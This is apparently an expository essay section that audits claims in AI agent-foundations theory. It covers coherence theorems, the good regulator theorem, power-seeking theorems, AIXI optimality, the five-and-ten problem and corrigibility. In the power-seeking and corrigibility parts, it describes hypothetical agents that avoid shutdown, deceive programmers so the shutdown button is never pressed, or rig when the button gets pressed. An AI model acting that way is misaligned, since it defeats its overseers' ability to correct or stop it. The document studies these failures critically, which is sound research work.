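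The popular claim requires showing that agents with incomplete preferences run into losses. The agent with the egg and the wedding album has incomplete preferences, but it avoids losses by following Thornley's rule of never taking an option it ranks below one it has turned down.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the gap is easy to fill. If an agent has no preference between two goods, he said, he would swap them in whichever direction completed a money pump, and he didn't expect the agent to object. But an agent that follows Thornley's rule does object to some swaps. Yudkowsky argued for transitivity with a money pump against an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Thornley answered that this rules out only cyclic preferences. If an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but has no preference between A and C, its preferences are neither cyclic nor transitive. Thornley had found the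 same confusion in Omohundro's paper.

Another commenter then raised a harder case for Thornley. Suppose this last agent is offered a choice between A and C. If it takes C, it can pay a penny to move up to B and another to move up to A, ending with A and two pence less. Thornley answered that an agent that foresees these trades takes A at the start. The commenter pointed out that it would take A even if A cost a penny, because losing one penny is better than losing two. Yet when there are no later offers, it sometimes takes C over A. The agent is therefore paying to avoid having more options. Thornley agreed that this looks irrational, though the agent never ends up with something worse than it could have had. He also said he had become less convinced that one should assume an advanced AI knows its future trades, and without that assumption this money pump seems to work.

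Some readers objected that Thornley should not have looked inside the agent, because decision theory concerns only what an agent does. An agent that keeps to its past choices may look from outside as if it has complete preferences. Thornley replied with an agent that pays to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla. The agent is wasting money if it cares about flavours, but it may be getting just what it wants if it cares about the sequence of trades. To predict whether it will stop, we first have to decide what its preferences are about. After that, its choices can reveal a gap in those preferences without anyone looking inside. I would add that a single sequence of trades usually fits some utility function, so the gap appears only across several choices.

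John Wentworth had a different picture of such agents. In *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019), he described them as committees in which every member has a utility function and a veto. Such a committee can refuse to swap mushroom pizza for pepperoni or pepperoni for mushroom without ever losing anything. Four years later he changed his mind. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) is an informal argument that the members would do better by signing a contract that completes the committee's preferences. The example uses these utilities:

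| | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Suppose that half the time John and David have a mushroom pizza and someone offers them anchovy, and half the time they have anchovy and someone offers them pepperoni. John vetoes the first trade and David vetoes the second, so they end up with mushroom or anchovy equally often, which is worth 1.5 to John and 2 to David on average. If they both give up their vetoes, they end up with anchovy or pepperoni equally often, which is worth 2 to John and 2.5 to David. When one offer is more common than the other, they can still both gain by waiving one of the vetoes only some of the time. Once they sign an agreement to waive their vetoes this way, they act like a single agent that ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom.

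Thornley replied that a veto on each trade is only one way to act on incomplete preferences. Under his Caprice Rule, the agent rejects a plan if another available plan is at least as good on all of the agent's utility functions and better on at least one. It chooses freely among the remaining plans. If it knows that it will be offered pepperoni after anchovy, it trades mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, without any contract.

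Wentworth answered that an agent can think ahead and still not know which trades it will be offered. Thornley therefore extended the rule to uncertain offers by having the agent compare the lotteries its plans lead to. In the pizza example, the extended rule forbids keeping both vetoes, as long as the agent makes its plan before it knows which pizza it will be holding. If it starts planning when it already has the mushroom pizza and expects only the anchovy offer, the rule allows it to refuse, and the gain from the contract is lost. Thornley accepts that a far-sighted designer might complete a short-sighted agent's preferences to avoid such losses. But the traditional claim was that the agent itself would see its losses and change its preferences, and an agent has no reason to do that if it doesn't know what it has missed.

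Sami Petersen formalised the defence of incomplete preferences in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). He distinguishes an agent that nobody can force into a sure loss from one that also never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. His rule has the agent choose a plan that it now finds acceptable and that was not worse than another available plan earlier on. He derives conditions under which this agent never foreseeably leaves itself worse off, and they don't depend on the size or complexity of the decision problem. One critic objected that the proposal ["frontloads all the trammelling"](#).

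Trammelling is the process by which an agent's past choices gradually force it to behave as if its preferences were complete. The critic of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* thought that Petersen's agent went through this whole process at the first step.

The parties also disagree about what counts as a loss when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two boxes holds the egg and which holds the album, and someone adds a dollar to the left box. The left box now offers the same chances as the right, but of slightly better prizes. However the coin lands, though, the agent will be choosing between an egg and an album, and it has no preference between those even with the dollar added. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* defends the view that the agent must prefer the left box, against the view that it may take either. The popular claim isn't precise enough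 to prove until someone specifies which of these views "dominated" refers to.

Thornley has the stronger case in the original dispute, because none of the cited theorems implies the claim and his agent is a counterexample to it under the assumptions he lists. Wentworth and Lorell's argument supports a narrower claim about designers who must fix an agent's preferences before they know what it will face. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth, 2024) later stated a result for an explicit setting, in which each state and action fully determine the next state and values attach to the state at a final time. Because these premises are explicit, readers can dispute whether an AI system satisfies them.

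### The good regulator theorem

A regulator is anything, such as a thermostat, that acts to keep an outcome steady. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning the two match part for part. They concluded that making a model is necessary.

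In their theorem, the system is in some state, the regulator takes an action, and the two together determine an outcome. The regulator succeeds to the extent that the outcome is predictable, which they measure by entropy:

$$H(Z)=-\sum_z P(z)\log_2 P(z)$$

Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same, and it rises as the probabilities spread out. Suppose half the nights are cold and half are warm. With the heater on, a greenhouse reaches 20 degrees on a cold night and 30 on a warm one. With the heater off, it reaches 10 and 20. A regulator that heats on cold nights and tosses a coin on warm nights to decide whether to heat gets 20 degrees three quarters of the time and 30 degrees otherwise, so the temperature has an entropy of about 0.81 bits. If the regulator always leaves the heater off on warm nights instead, the temperature is always 20 and the entropy is zero.

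The proof uses the same idea. If a regulator sometimes causes one outcome and sometimes another in the same state, it can lower the entropy by always causing whichever is more common overall. The best regulators therefore produce a single outcome in each state. Several actions might produce that outcome, and choosing among them at random works equally well but is unnecessary. Without the randomness, the action is a function of the state, such as turning the heater on when it is cold and off when it is warm. In the theorem, "model" means only this kind of function, and only the simplest of the best regulators have to be one.

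People often cite the good regulator theorem for much more than it proves. *good regulator theorem* (2021) notes that machine learning researchers usually take it as a strong argument for model-based methods, in which a system learns to predict its environment and plans with those predictions. Model-free methods instead learn what to do in each situation without learning to predict what will happen. They can produce a table that lists the best action for each state, and such a table also satisfies the theorem.

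A regulator that ignores the system altogether can also achieve zero entropy. If the gardener can move the plants to a deep cellar that always stays at 12 degrees, moving them there every night gives an entropy of zero. This rule is trivially a function of the weather, but nobody would call it a model of the weather. A cellar that froze the plants every night would also give an entropy of zero.

Wentworth (2021) wrote in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that the title and summary of the original Good Regulator paper may be the most misleading he had seen on a mathematics paper. His repair adds a condition that does force the regulator to have something like a model. The regulator receives information about the system and must store what it needs in a limited memory before it learns which of many tasks it faces. It then has to act on what it stored.

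Suppose a farmer looks at the evening sky and leaves a note for a colleague, who must decide in the morning whether to protect a $100 crop from rain. The colleague should pay for protection if it costs less than $100 times the probability of rain. If protection always costs $35, the note need only contain "yes" or "no". But if the farmer doesn't know the cost, using the same note for a 30% and a 40% chance of rain will lead to a mistake in one of those cases whenever the cost is between $30 and $40. The shortest note that always works has to convey the probability itself, which is a model in the ordinary sense.

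The conclusion of Wentworth's theorem depends on the later tasks being varied and the note being as short as possible. If the note could be longer, the farmer could leave a photograph of the sky, which contains everything the colleague needs without stating any probability. The theorem therefore applies to optimal regulators with no spare memory, while a real controller may be suboptimal and have memory to spare.

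Other researchers have extended or reinterpreted the 1970 good regulator theorem. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* drops the assumption that state and action fully determine the outcome. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note that many simple artificial creatures do their jobs with no apparent model inside. They prove that whenever an agent can perform a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having and updating beliefs about its environment. Their theorem covers far more agents than the 1970 one, but the model is part of the observer's interpretation, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a model inside the agent.

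### Power-seeking theorems

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) studies agents that maximise reward in a finite environment they can fully observe. It proves that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep more options open.

A robot at a junction can go left, which switches it off, or right, which keeps it on and lets it finish in either the kitchen or the hall. Only the reward for its final state counts. The rewards for the three final states (off, kitchen and hall) are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, so each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. Two of the three are on the right, so going right is optimal with probability 2/3. With *n* final states on the right and one on the left, the probability is *n*/(*n* + 1).

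The theorem doesn't depend on a particular distribution. Any three different rewards can be assigned to the three final states in six ways, and in four of them the highest reward is on the right. "Most reward functions" means most of these rearrangements.

The popular claim is that a capable AI system with almost any goal will resist being switched off and try to gain power. One step missing between the theorem and this claim is an argument that the modeller has counted the final states correctly. Suppose the robot can switch off by the door or by the window, and the modeller treats these as two states with independent rewards. There are now two final states on each side, so going right, which avoids switching off, is optimal with probability 1/2. If the modeller counts ten places to switch off, the probability falls to 1/6, even though the robot and the building have not changed.

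A defender could say that nobody cares where a robot switches off, so all the switched-off states should have the same reward, which brings the answer back to 2/3. That is reasonable, but it relies on knowing what people care about, and the assumption of independent rewards was meant to make that knowledge unnecessary. The defender could also say that a robot that stays on has far more futures to choose from. This is the strongest part of the argument and is probably true of most robots, but the theorem assumes it rather than proving it.

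Another missing step is to account for how developers choose rewards, since they don't draw them at random. If half of all developers give the highest reward for switching off when asked, and the other half choose as if at random, then going right is optimal in only a third of cases. The theorem remains true because it is about the number of possible reward functions, not which of them developers choose.

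Some departures from optimality change the result only a little. A robot that finds the best final state 80% of the time, and otherwise turns left or right at random, still goes right with probability 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/2, or about 63%, compared with 67% for an optimal robot. But training may produce an agent that isn't trying to maximise its reward at all. *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (Turner, 2022) argues that reward during training strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that the resulting system need not value reward. If so, a theorem about the best policy for a reward function may be little help in predicting what the trained system will do.

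In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli dropped the assumption that the agent is optimal. They require only that changing some setting, such as which state has the high reward, can redirect the agent's choices. For most settings, such an agent still goes where there are more options. This covers many imperfect agents, but the result is still only about most settings, so applying it to trained agents requires a separate argument that training doesn't favour the exceptions. The 2021 paper had cautioned that its results do not prove that superintelligent systems would seek power, so the stronger claim comes from some people who cite it.

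Philosophers have since examined the wider idea that very different goals call for the same means. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Dmitri Gallow supposed that an agent's desires are random and asked which choices become more likely. He found a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's desires or give it more choices later, but no bias towards several other commonly cited means, such as acquiring resources. In *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney found some truth in the idea but doubted that it predicts much, because one often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. He thought it more informative about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

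### Comparing a claim with its theorem

An exchange under Thornley's post illustrates a way to find such errors. A critic complained that hardly anyone believed the claim he was attacking, that every sufficiently advanced AI will maximise expected utility. Thornley answered by writing out the weaker claim he had in mind: for any agent that cannot be represented as maximising expected utility, there is at least one situation in which it will choose a dominated strategy. With the claim in that form, a reader can put it next to the theorem. Let *U* mean that an agent maximises expected utility, *D* that it chooses a dominated strategy in some situation, and *C* and *T* that its preferences are complete and transitive. Leaving out technical conditions, the claim is

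$$\text{for every agent } a:\quad \neg U(a)\Rightarrow D(a)$$

and the complete class theorem supports only

$$\text{for every agent } a:\quad C(a)\wedge T(a)\wedge\neg U(a)\Rightarrow D(a).$$

The next step is to look for an agent that lacks one of the extra properties and see whether the conclusion still holds, which leads to the agent with the egg and the album.

In other cases the claim and the theorem differ in a word like "every", "some" or "most". The claim about regulators covers every good regulator, but the 1970 proof covers only the simplest ones. The claim about power concerns the reward function or system that developers actually end up with, while Turner's theorem concerns most rearrangements of the rewards. Ordinary words with technical definitions also need to be replaced by those definitions. Replacing "model" with "function from states to actions" makes the good regulator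 theorem sound much less surprising, and one reader who worked through it, in *Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem*, judged it correct but trivial.

Finding these errors doesn't take advanced mathematics. Thornley remarked that anyone could have spotted the error about coherence by looking up the cited theorems, yet it went uncorrected for more than a decade. Errors are harder to find when the original paper is unclear. Conant and Ashby's paper has more than 1,700 citations, according to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, but it uses unusual notation and never clearly states what it proves. The mathematician John Baez got stuck reading it, so he guessed at the theorem and proved his own version.

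## Testing whether a definition captures what was meant

Nobody can prove a definition's adequacy, which is how well it matches the idea its author had in mind. Thornley could compare the popular claim about coherence with the complete class theorem symbol by symbol, but no one can compare a definition with the idea behind it that way, because the idea is informal. Anyone who makes the idea precise enough to use in a proof has written a second definition, which might also be wrong. Cryptographers have the same difficulty with their definitions of security.

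Researchers can test a definition by asking whether it excludes anything, trying it on a simple case, comparing it with requirements they wrote down beforehand, or seeing whether people who started from different ideas reached the same definition. A bad enough failure can show that the definition is wrong, but passing all of these tests doesn't show that it is right.

### Optimality that excludes nothing

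Calling AIXI the best possible learner requires a definition of "best". Hutter offered Pareto optimality in the 2002 paper *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal is short. A policy that did at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one would have a higher weighted average of expected rewards, but AIXI already maximises that average. Hutter described Pareto optimality as a necessary condition for an agent that aims to be optimal.

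Thirteen years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that every policy, even one that always goes left, is Pareto optimal when the class contains all computable environments. Suppose a rival policy earns more than the always-left policy in some maze. The two policies must act differently at some point, say on the fifth step, after a particular series of observations. Another environment can produce those same observations for the first four steps, then give a reward of 1 at every step from then on if the agent goes left on the fifth step, and 0 forever otherwise. The always-left policy earns more than its rival there, so the rival does not do at least as well in every environment. This environment is in the class because a program can run it by storing only a finite history and one action. The same construction works for any policy and any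 rival.

Hutter's theorem is still true, but it no longer distinguishes AIXI from any other agent. Anyone can test another definition the same way, by checking whether an obviously bad agent satisfies it.

Hutter had also proved that AIXI has a stronger property, balanced Pareto optimality, which requires the highest possible weighted average of expected reward across environments. Most policies fail this test, but the result depends on the weights. AIXI's weights come from program lengths, which depend on the choice of universal Turing machine, in effect the programming language. In related theories, this choice hardly matters. It changes the length of the shortest program for a string by at most a constant, because a translator of fixed length can run programs from one language in another. It also adds at most a constant to the number of mistakes Solomonoff's predictor makes on a computable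 sequence. The predictor receives each new bit regardless of what it predicted, so it can recover from a bad start. AIXI receives only the results of the actions it takes, and Leike and Hutter showed that a bad choice of language can prevent it from ever recovering.

They used the kind of starting weights already mentioned, which keep AIXI from testing any departure from a certain policy. This "dogmatic prior" combines an ordinary mixture $\xi$ with an environment $\nu$ that punishes departures from a computable policy $\pi$ and otherwise behaves just as $\xi$ predicts:

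$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

While the agent follows $\pi$, the two parts make identical predictions, so no observation can change their relative weights. The agent can expect at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ from departing. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the punishing environment keeps 99% of the weight and a departure is worth at most 0.0099, where the maximum reward is 1. The agent therefore sticks to $\pi$ as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. Leike and Hutter's example is a policy that predicts one bit in three correctly. With the matching prior, AIXI would keep scoring one third, even though tossing a coin would score one half.

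Leike and Hutter built a language in which every policy is exactly optimal for an agent with a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps and two possible actions. Each program begins with $m$ bits that tell the environment which of the agent's actions to reverse. All patterns of reversal have equal weight, so whatever the agent does, the actions that reach the environment are like coin tosses. Leike and Hutter call this language unnatural because its shortest program is longer than $m$ bits.

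These results also affect Shane Legg and Hutter's well-known measure of intelligence, which scores an agent by its expected reward in the weighted mixture. AIXI gets the top score by definition when both use the same language, but an AIXI built on one language can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a measure built on another. With some choices of language, an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the top.

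Leike and Hutter considered one way to require a natural choice of language, which is that short translators must exist between it and some reference language. This only moves the problem to choosing the reference language, and it may not even exclude the dogmatic prior. By their figures, with $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs at most 7 extra bits to run the reference machine's programs. The translator in the other direction is longer, but its length grows only with the complexity of the reference machine, the policy and $\varepsilon$, so it could be short for a policy as simple as doing nothing.

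Other definitions of "best" do exclude some agents. Asymptotic optimality requires that, in every environment, an agent's prospects approach the best available from its current situation. AIXI doesn't meet even a weak version, in which the shortfall has to vanish only on average over time. An agent called BayesExp does, by exploring more. However, the definition also counts an agent trapped in a pit as optimal, because no agent could do better from there. *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022) includes a proof that every asymptotically optimal agent eventually becomes incapacitated.

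| Meaning of "best" | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Highest reward in the true environment | The agent would have to know the environment in advance |
| Pareto optimality | Every policy qualifies |
| Balanced Pareto optimality | The answer depends on the programming language |
| Weak asymptotic optimality | AIXI fails, and agents that qualify may ruin themselves |
| Strong asymptotic optimality | No deterministic agent qualifies, and randomised ones that do may ruin themselves |

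Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence and left open what a good criterion would be. The pit example also shows that a definition can exclude many things and still fail in a case simple enough to describe in one sentence.

### The five-and-ten problem

The best-known simple case of this kind is a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the program of an agent that cares only about money. The agent knows its own program and the program of its universe, which pays out whatever the agent takes. It searches at length for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take $5, I get *x*, and if I take $10, I get *y*". If it finds such a proof with *x* greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10.

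This looks like a sensible way to define choosing the better action, but if the search is long enough, the agent takes the $5. Write $A$ for what the agent takes and $U$ for what the universe pays, and let $P$ be the sentence

$$(A=5\rightarrow U=5)\;\wedge\;(A=10\rightarrow U=0).$$

The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose that $P$ has a proof. The agent will find it, or an earlier proof that also favours $5, and will take the $5.
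2. The universe then pays $5, so the first half of $P$ is true.
3. The agent does not take the $10, so the second half is true as well. In formal logic, "if S, then T" is false only when S is true and T is false, so it is true whenever S is false.
4. Therefore, if $P$ is provable, $P$ is true. The agent can prove this because it knows both programs.
5. By Löb's theorem, $P$ is provable.
6. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

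Step 5 uses Löb's theorem, which applies to any formal system strong enough to reason about its own proofs. If such a system proves "if S is provable, then S", it also proves S. An essay in Inference explains why this is unexpected. If the system's axioms are true, everything it proves is true, so "if S is provable, then S" holds for every sentence S. Yet the system can prove this only for sentences it can also prove outright.

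The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence L that means "if L is provable, then S". Suppose that L is provable. The system can then prove "if L is provable, then S", and by checking the proof of L, it can also prove that L is provable. From these two results it can prove S. So if L is provable, S is provable, and by the theorem's premise, S is true. The system can carry out this whole argument, so it can prove "if L is provable, then S", which is L itself. L is therefore provable, and so is S.

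Löb's theorem guarantees only that a proof exists, but a real agent has limited time to search for it. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) proved a version for reasoners with limited resources, so the problem can also arise for agents that can't search forever.

A reader in the online discussion *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* doubted step 1, arguing that the agent must also prove that it won't first find a proof favouring the $10, and that it has no way to guarantee this. The objection doesn't apply to the agent above, because only a proof favouring the $5 can end its search, but it does apply to an agent that acts on the first proof of either kind. If that agent tries short proofs first, it takes the $10, since it is easy to prove that each bill pays its face value. *Embedded Agency* points out that this can fail if someone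 rewrites the universe's program to do the same thing in a way that is harder to predict. The proof favouring the $10 then gets longer, while the misleading proof favouring the $5 hardly does, so the agent may find the misleading one first.

Benja Fallenstein first noticed the problem of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in updateless decision theory (UDT), a close relative of functional decision theory. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* illustrates it with an agent that accepts a proof from outside, checks it, and obeys it if it is valid. A malicious person can control this agent using only valid proofs. Benson-Tilsen (2014) later proved general results about agents that search for proofs and know too much about themselves.

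These proofs are all valid, but the definition uses the wrong kind of "if". When people say "if I took the $10, I would get nothing", they mean that taking it would lead to their getting nothing, whereas the formal sentence is true merely because the agent doesn't take the $10. Nobody has yet found a fully satisfactory replacement for the formal "if".

### Repairs and what they cost

One repair is the "chicken rule", which tells the agent to take any action that it proves it won't take. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes being willing to defy proofs about oneself as the way to avoid misleading proofs. If the agent proved that it wouldn't take the $10, it would take it and make the proof's conclusion false, so a consistent system can't contain such a proof.

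The rule doesn't help in a puzzle called *Troll Bridge*. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses as a result of inconsistent reasoning. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing leads to an explosion. If it crosses anyway, either it has also proved that crossing is safe, or the chicken rule has made it cross because it proved that it wouldn't. Either way, its reasoning is inconsistent, so the troll blows up the bridge. So if there is a proof that crossing leads to an explosion, then crossing does lead to one, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. The agent therefore never crosses, even though its reasoning is consistent and the bridge would have been safe.

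Scott Garrabrant informally conjectured that if "this action leads to X" has a much shorter proof than "this action doesn't lead to X", then the action really would lead to X. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a universe in which option 2 always pays 5. Option 1 pays 10 if Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, is consistent, and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes option 1 only if Peano arithmetic proves that option 1 pays 10.

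Almost every mathematician believes that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so option 1 seems to pay 10. Suppose the agent takes option 1. Then Peano arithmetic proves that option 1 pays 10, and it can also check that the agent takes option 1, so it proves its own consistency. Kurt Gödel showed that only an inconsistent system can do that, so in that case option 1 must pay 0. This argument is a short proof that taking option 1 leads to 0, and if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it contains no proof of the opposite. The conjecture therefore gives the wrong answer.

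Another popular suggestion is to rely on the agent's uncertainty, because an agent may know its own program perfectly but can't be sure of its hardware. *Embedded Agency* argues that an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still go wrong within that 95%. The uncertainty can also distort what the agent expects from the alternatives. For example, an agent that nearly always turns left might turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It concludes that turning right goes badly, because it would be malfunctioning if it did so, and it keeps turning left.

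An agent could instead try every action occasionally, at moments it cannot predict, and learn what happens. This often works, but a rare, unpredictable act can have a different result from the same act done habitually. For example, an interviewer who is an excellent judge of character might overlook a single theft that nobody could have foreseen, but wouldn't hire a habitual thief as a security guard. An applicant who learned from the single theft would wrongly conclude that habitual stealing doesn't affect the chance of being hired.

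The other repairs limit what the agent can reason about. A commenter on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* saw that the misleading proof fails if the agent's proof system doesn't include the agent's own program. But this restores the separation between an agent and its world, which researchers in this area were trying to do without. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) changes the logic instead. It shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences about its own beliefs, and it offers two replacements that avoid Löb's theorem. Any such replacement has to give up at least one of the conditions behind the theorem. One is that an agent that knows something also knows that it knows it, which many philosophers would be willing to give up. Another is that an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows.

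### Requirements written beforehand

When a notion is familiar, researchers can test a definition against obvious judgments, such as that $10 is better than $5. When it is less familiar, they can write down what a definition must do before they propose one, which makes it harder to excuse a failure later.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, did this for agents that accept correction. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, and they studied the simplest intervention, which is pressing a button to shut it down. They wanted a utility function that combines the agent's normal goal with a goal of shutting down when someone presses the button. They required that it:

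1. gives the agent a reason to shut down if someone presses the button
2. gives it no reason to prevent anyone from pressing the button
3. gives it no reason to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it
4. gives it a reason to make sure that any agents it builds also obey the button
5. otherwise makes it pursue its normal goal.

The obvious approach, using the normal utility when the button is not pressed and a shutdown utility when it is, works only if the two cases have about the same utility for the agent. Suppose normal running has a utility of 100, shutting down has a utility of 10, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button. The agent's expected utility is 55. If it can give up 5 to deceive its programmers so that they never press the button, its expected utility rises to 95, so it deceives them. If shutting down has a utility of 200 instead, the agent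 does better when it is shut down and may misbehave to bring that about.

Stuart Armstrong had already proposed a way to keep them equal. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person sitting with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that turned against people, and asked how to make the AI indifferent to the explosion. The 2015 paper, of which he was a co-author, tests a variation on his method. Let $U_N$ be the normal utility, $U_S$ the shutdown utility and $a$ the agent's action before it learns whether anyone has pressed the button. If someone presses it, the agent receives $U_S$ plus a correction:

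$$f(a)=E[U_N\mid\text{not pressed};a]-E[U_S\mid\text{pressed};a]$$

The correction compensates the agent for what it would have earned without the press and takes away what it expects from shutting down. This makes the expected utility of each action the same whether or not anyone presses the button:

$$E[U;a]=E[U_N\mid\text{not pressed};a]$$

The agent therefore acts, until it sees the button pressed, as if nobody will ever press it.

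Soares and colleagues then checked the method against their list of requirements. It meets the first, because the correction doesn't depend on what the agent does after the button is pressed, so the agent still shuts down. In a sense it also meets the fifth, because the agent pursues its normal goal as if there were no button.

The method fails the fourth requirement completely. An agent writing software to control the heavy machinery on a building site would have to do a little extra work to make the machines stop when someone presses the button. Since the agent acts as if nobody will press the button, it won't do this work if that would set back its normal goal even slightly. A severe penalty for leaving the machines running makes no difference, because the correction cancels it.

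The second and third requirements fail in a stranger way. Suppose that, by the agent's normal utility, a fair coin is worth 10 if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, it expects 5. But it can build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected normal utility, given no press, is 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, and half the time it shuts itself down. By the same reasoning, it would remove an arm that pressed the button on heads. Although the agent has no incentive to change the chance of a press as such, it will arrange for the press to happen when the outcome is bad.

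The list was useful even though the proposal failed, because it showed which failures might be repairable. Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about "what if" might remove the incentive to build the arm. They were less hopeful about the building site, because the fourth and fifth requirements conflict. The agent is supposed to act exactly as if it had only its normal goal, but also to spend effort on preserving the button, and the list doesn't specify how much effort is enough. An agent told to preserve the button no matter how much effort it takes might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down.

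*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) judged that researchers had made little progress on defining useful and corrigible goals since that list appeared. Not everyone agrees. A 2019 design comes with proofs that, under stated conditions, it meets the five requirements and a sixth. Even if those proofs are right, someone would still have to show that the conditions hold for a real system and that the list omits nothing important. Soares and colleagues presented the list as a minimum and said they were not yet sure what corrigible behaviour involves.

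### Agreement between independent routes

Among concepts related to agency, computability has the most successful formal definition. In the 1930s, Alonzo Church defined the computable functions with a system for rewriting expressions, Kurt Gödel used sets of equations, and Alan Turing used an imagined machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Mathematicians proved that these very different definitions describe the same functions. This agreement is evidence, though not proof, that the definitions match the informal idea of following a procedure step by step, because it is very unlikely that separate mistakes would lead all three to the same wrong set of functions.

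Different meanings of "best" give different answers, so AIXI lacks the support that comes from separate definitions agreeing. Logical induction has partial support. No one has shown that several definitions of good reasoning under logical uncertainty are equivalent, but the logical induction criterion implies many properties that people had asked for separately.

More precisely, the criterion is that no polynomial-time trader exploits the market. A trader exploits the market if the possible values of its cash and shares, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. The possible values on a given day are those under each assignment of true or false to sentences that a theorem-proving program has not yet ruled out.

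Suppose the market keeps charging 30 cents for shares in statements that a particular distant digit of π is 7, and about one in ten of these statements is true. A trader can sell the shares at 30 cents and pay out an average of 10 cents on each. If it waits for old bets to be settled before making many new ones, it risks only a limited sum while its profits grow without bound. The criterion rules this out, so the prices must eventually move towards 10 cents. Or suppose A implies B, and the market keeps pricing A at 60 cents and B at 40. A trader that sells A and buys B makes 20 cents at once and can't lose it later, because B pays out whenever A does. The market therefore can't keep pricing A above B.

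Garrabrant and colleagues list 16 or more properties that people have wanted from a reasoner of this kind, and trace some of them to I. J. Good in 1950, Haim Gaifman in 1964, and Ian Hacking and Leonard Savage in 1967. The list includes keeping beliefs consistent in the limit, learning statistical patterns, being well calibrated, and avoiding certainty about statements that nobody has proved or disproved. Most of the properties are not about trading, so the fact that they follow from the criterion is some evidence for it. The evidence is weaker than it is for computability, because Garrabrant and colleagues chose which properties to include and weren't sure that all of them are desirable. They question, for example, whether a good reasoner must always know what it knows. Their algorithm also lacks some of the listed properties, since it uses its resources inefficiently and can't focus on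 the questions that matter for a decision.

The larger weakness is that the guarantees cover only the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. A trader can make only a finite profit in a finite number of days, so a market whose prices were nonsense for a million years and then became good would still meet the criterion. The criterion therefore doesn't rule out any prices on the dates a user might care about. Its agreement with older requirements still supports the claim that it captures part of good reasoning.

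### Whether odd cases are good evidence

Many of these tests rely on intuitions about strange situations, such as meeting a troll who checks the consistency of arithmetic. People's intuitions developed in ordinary life, so when one conflicts with a definition, the intuition may be what is wrong. Mathematicians have sometimes sided with the definition. In 1872, Karl Weierstrass presented a curve that is continuous by the standard definition but so jagged that it has no tangent at any point. Many mathematicians found it repellent, but they kept the definition and changed their idea of what a continuous curve could look like.

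A commenter on *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* also argued that the breakdown isn't inevitable, and that researchers usually have to alter an algorithm before they can run the test on it, so they may be studying a fault they introduced.

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* answers the doubt about intuition by arguing that the proof itself gives us reason to trust our intuition about option 1. The proof starts from the agent's choice and works back to the conclusion that arithmetic is inconsistent. But an agent can't make arithmetic inconsistent by choosing option 1, so anyone who wants to know what the choice would lead to has good reason to reject the definition's answer. This also explains where the definition went wrong.

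The five-and-ten problem is even stronger evidence. Its set-up is odd, but nobody who wants money thinks that $5 is better than $10. The problem matters because the confusion appears even when the agent knows everything about its world and only has to pick the larger sum. *Embedded Agency* makes clear that the worry isn't that future machines will get stuck on this particular choice. The verdict on Troll Bridge is less certain, because someone could argue that an agent that can't rule out its own inconsistency should stay off the bridge. Some of the cases that philosophers have raised against functional decision theory are even weaker evidence, because people who understand them well still disagree about what the agent should do.

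## Why dense theoretical work is hard to audit

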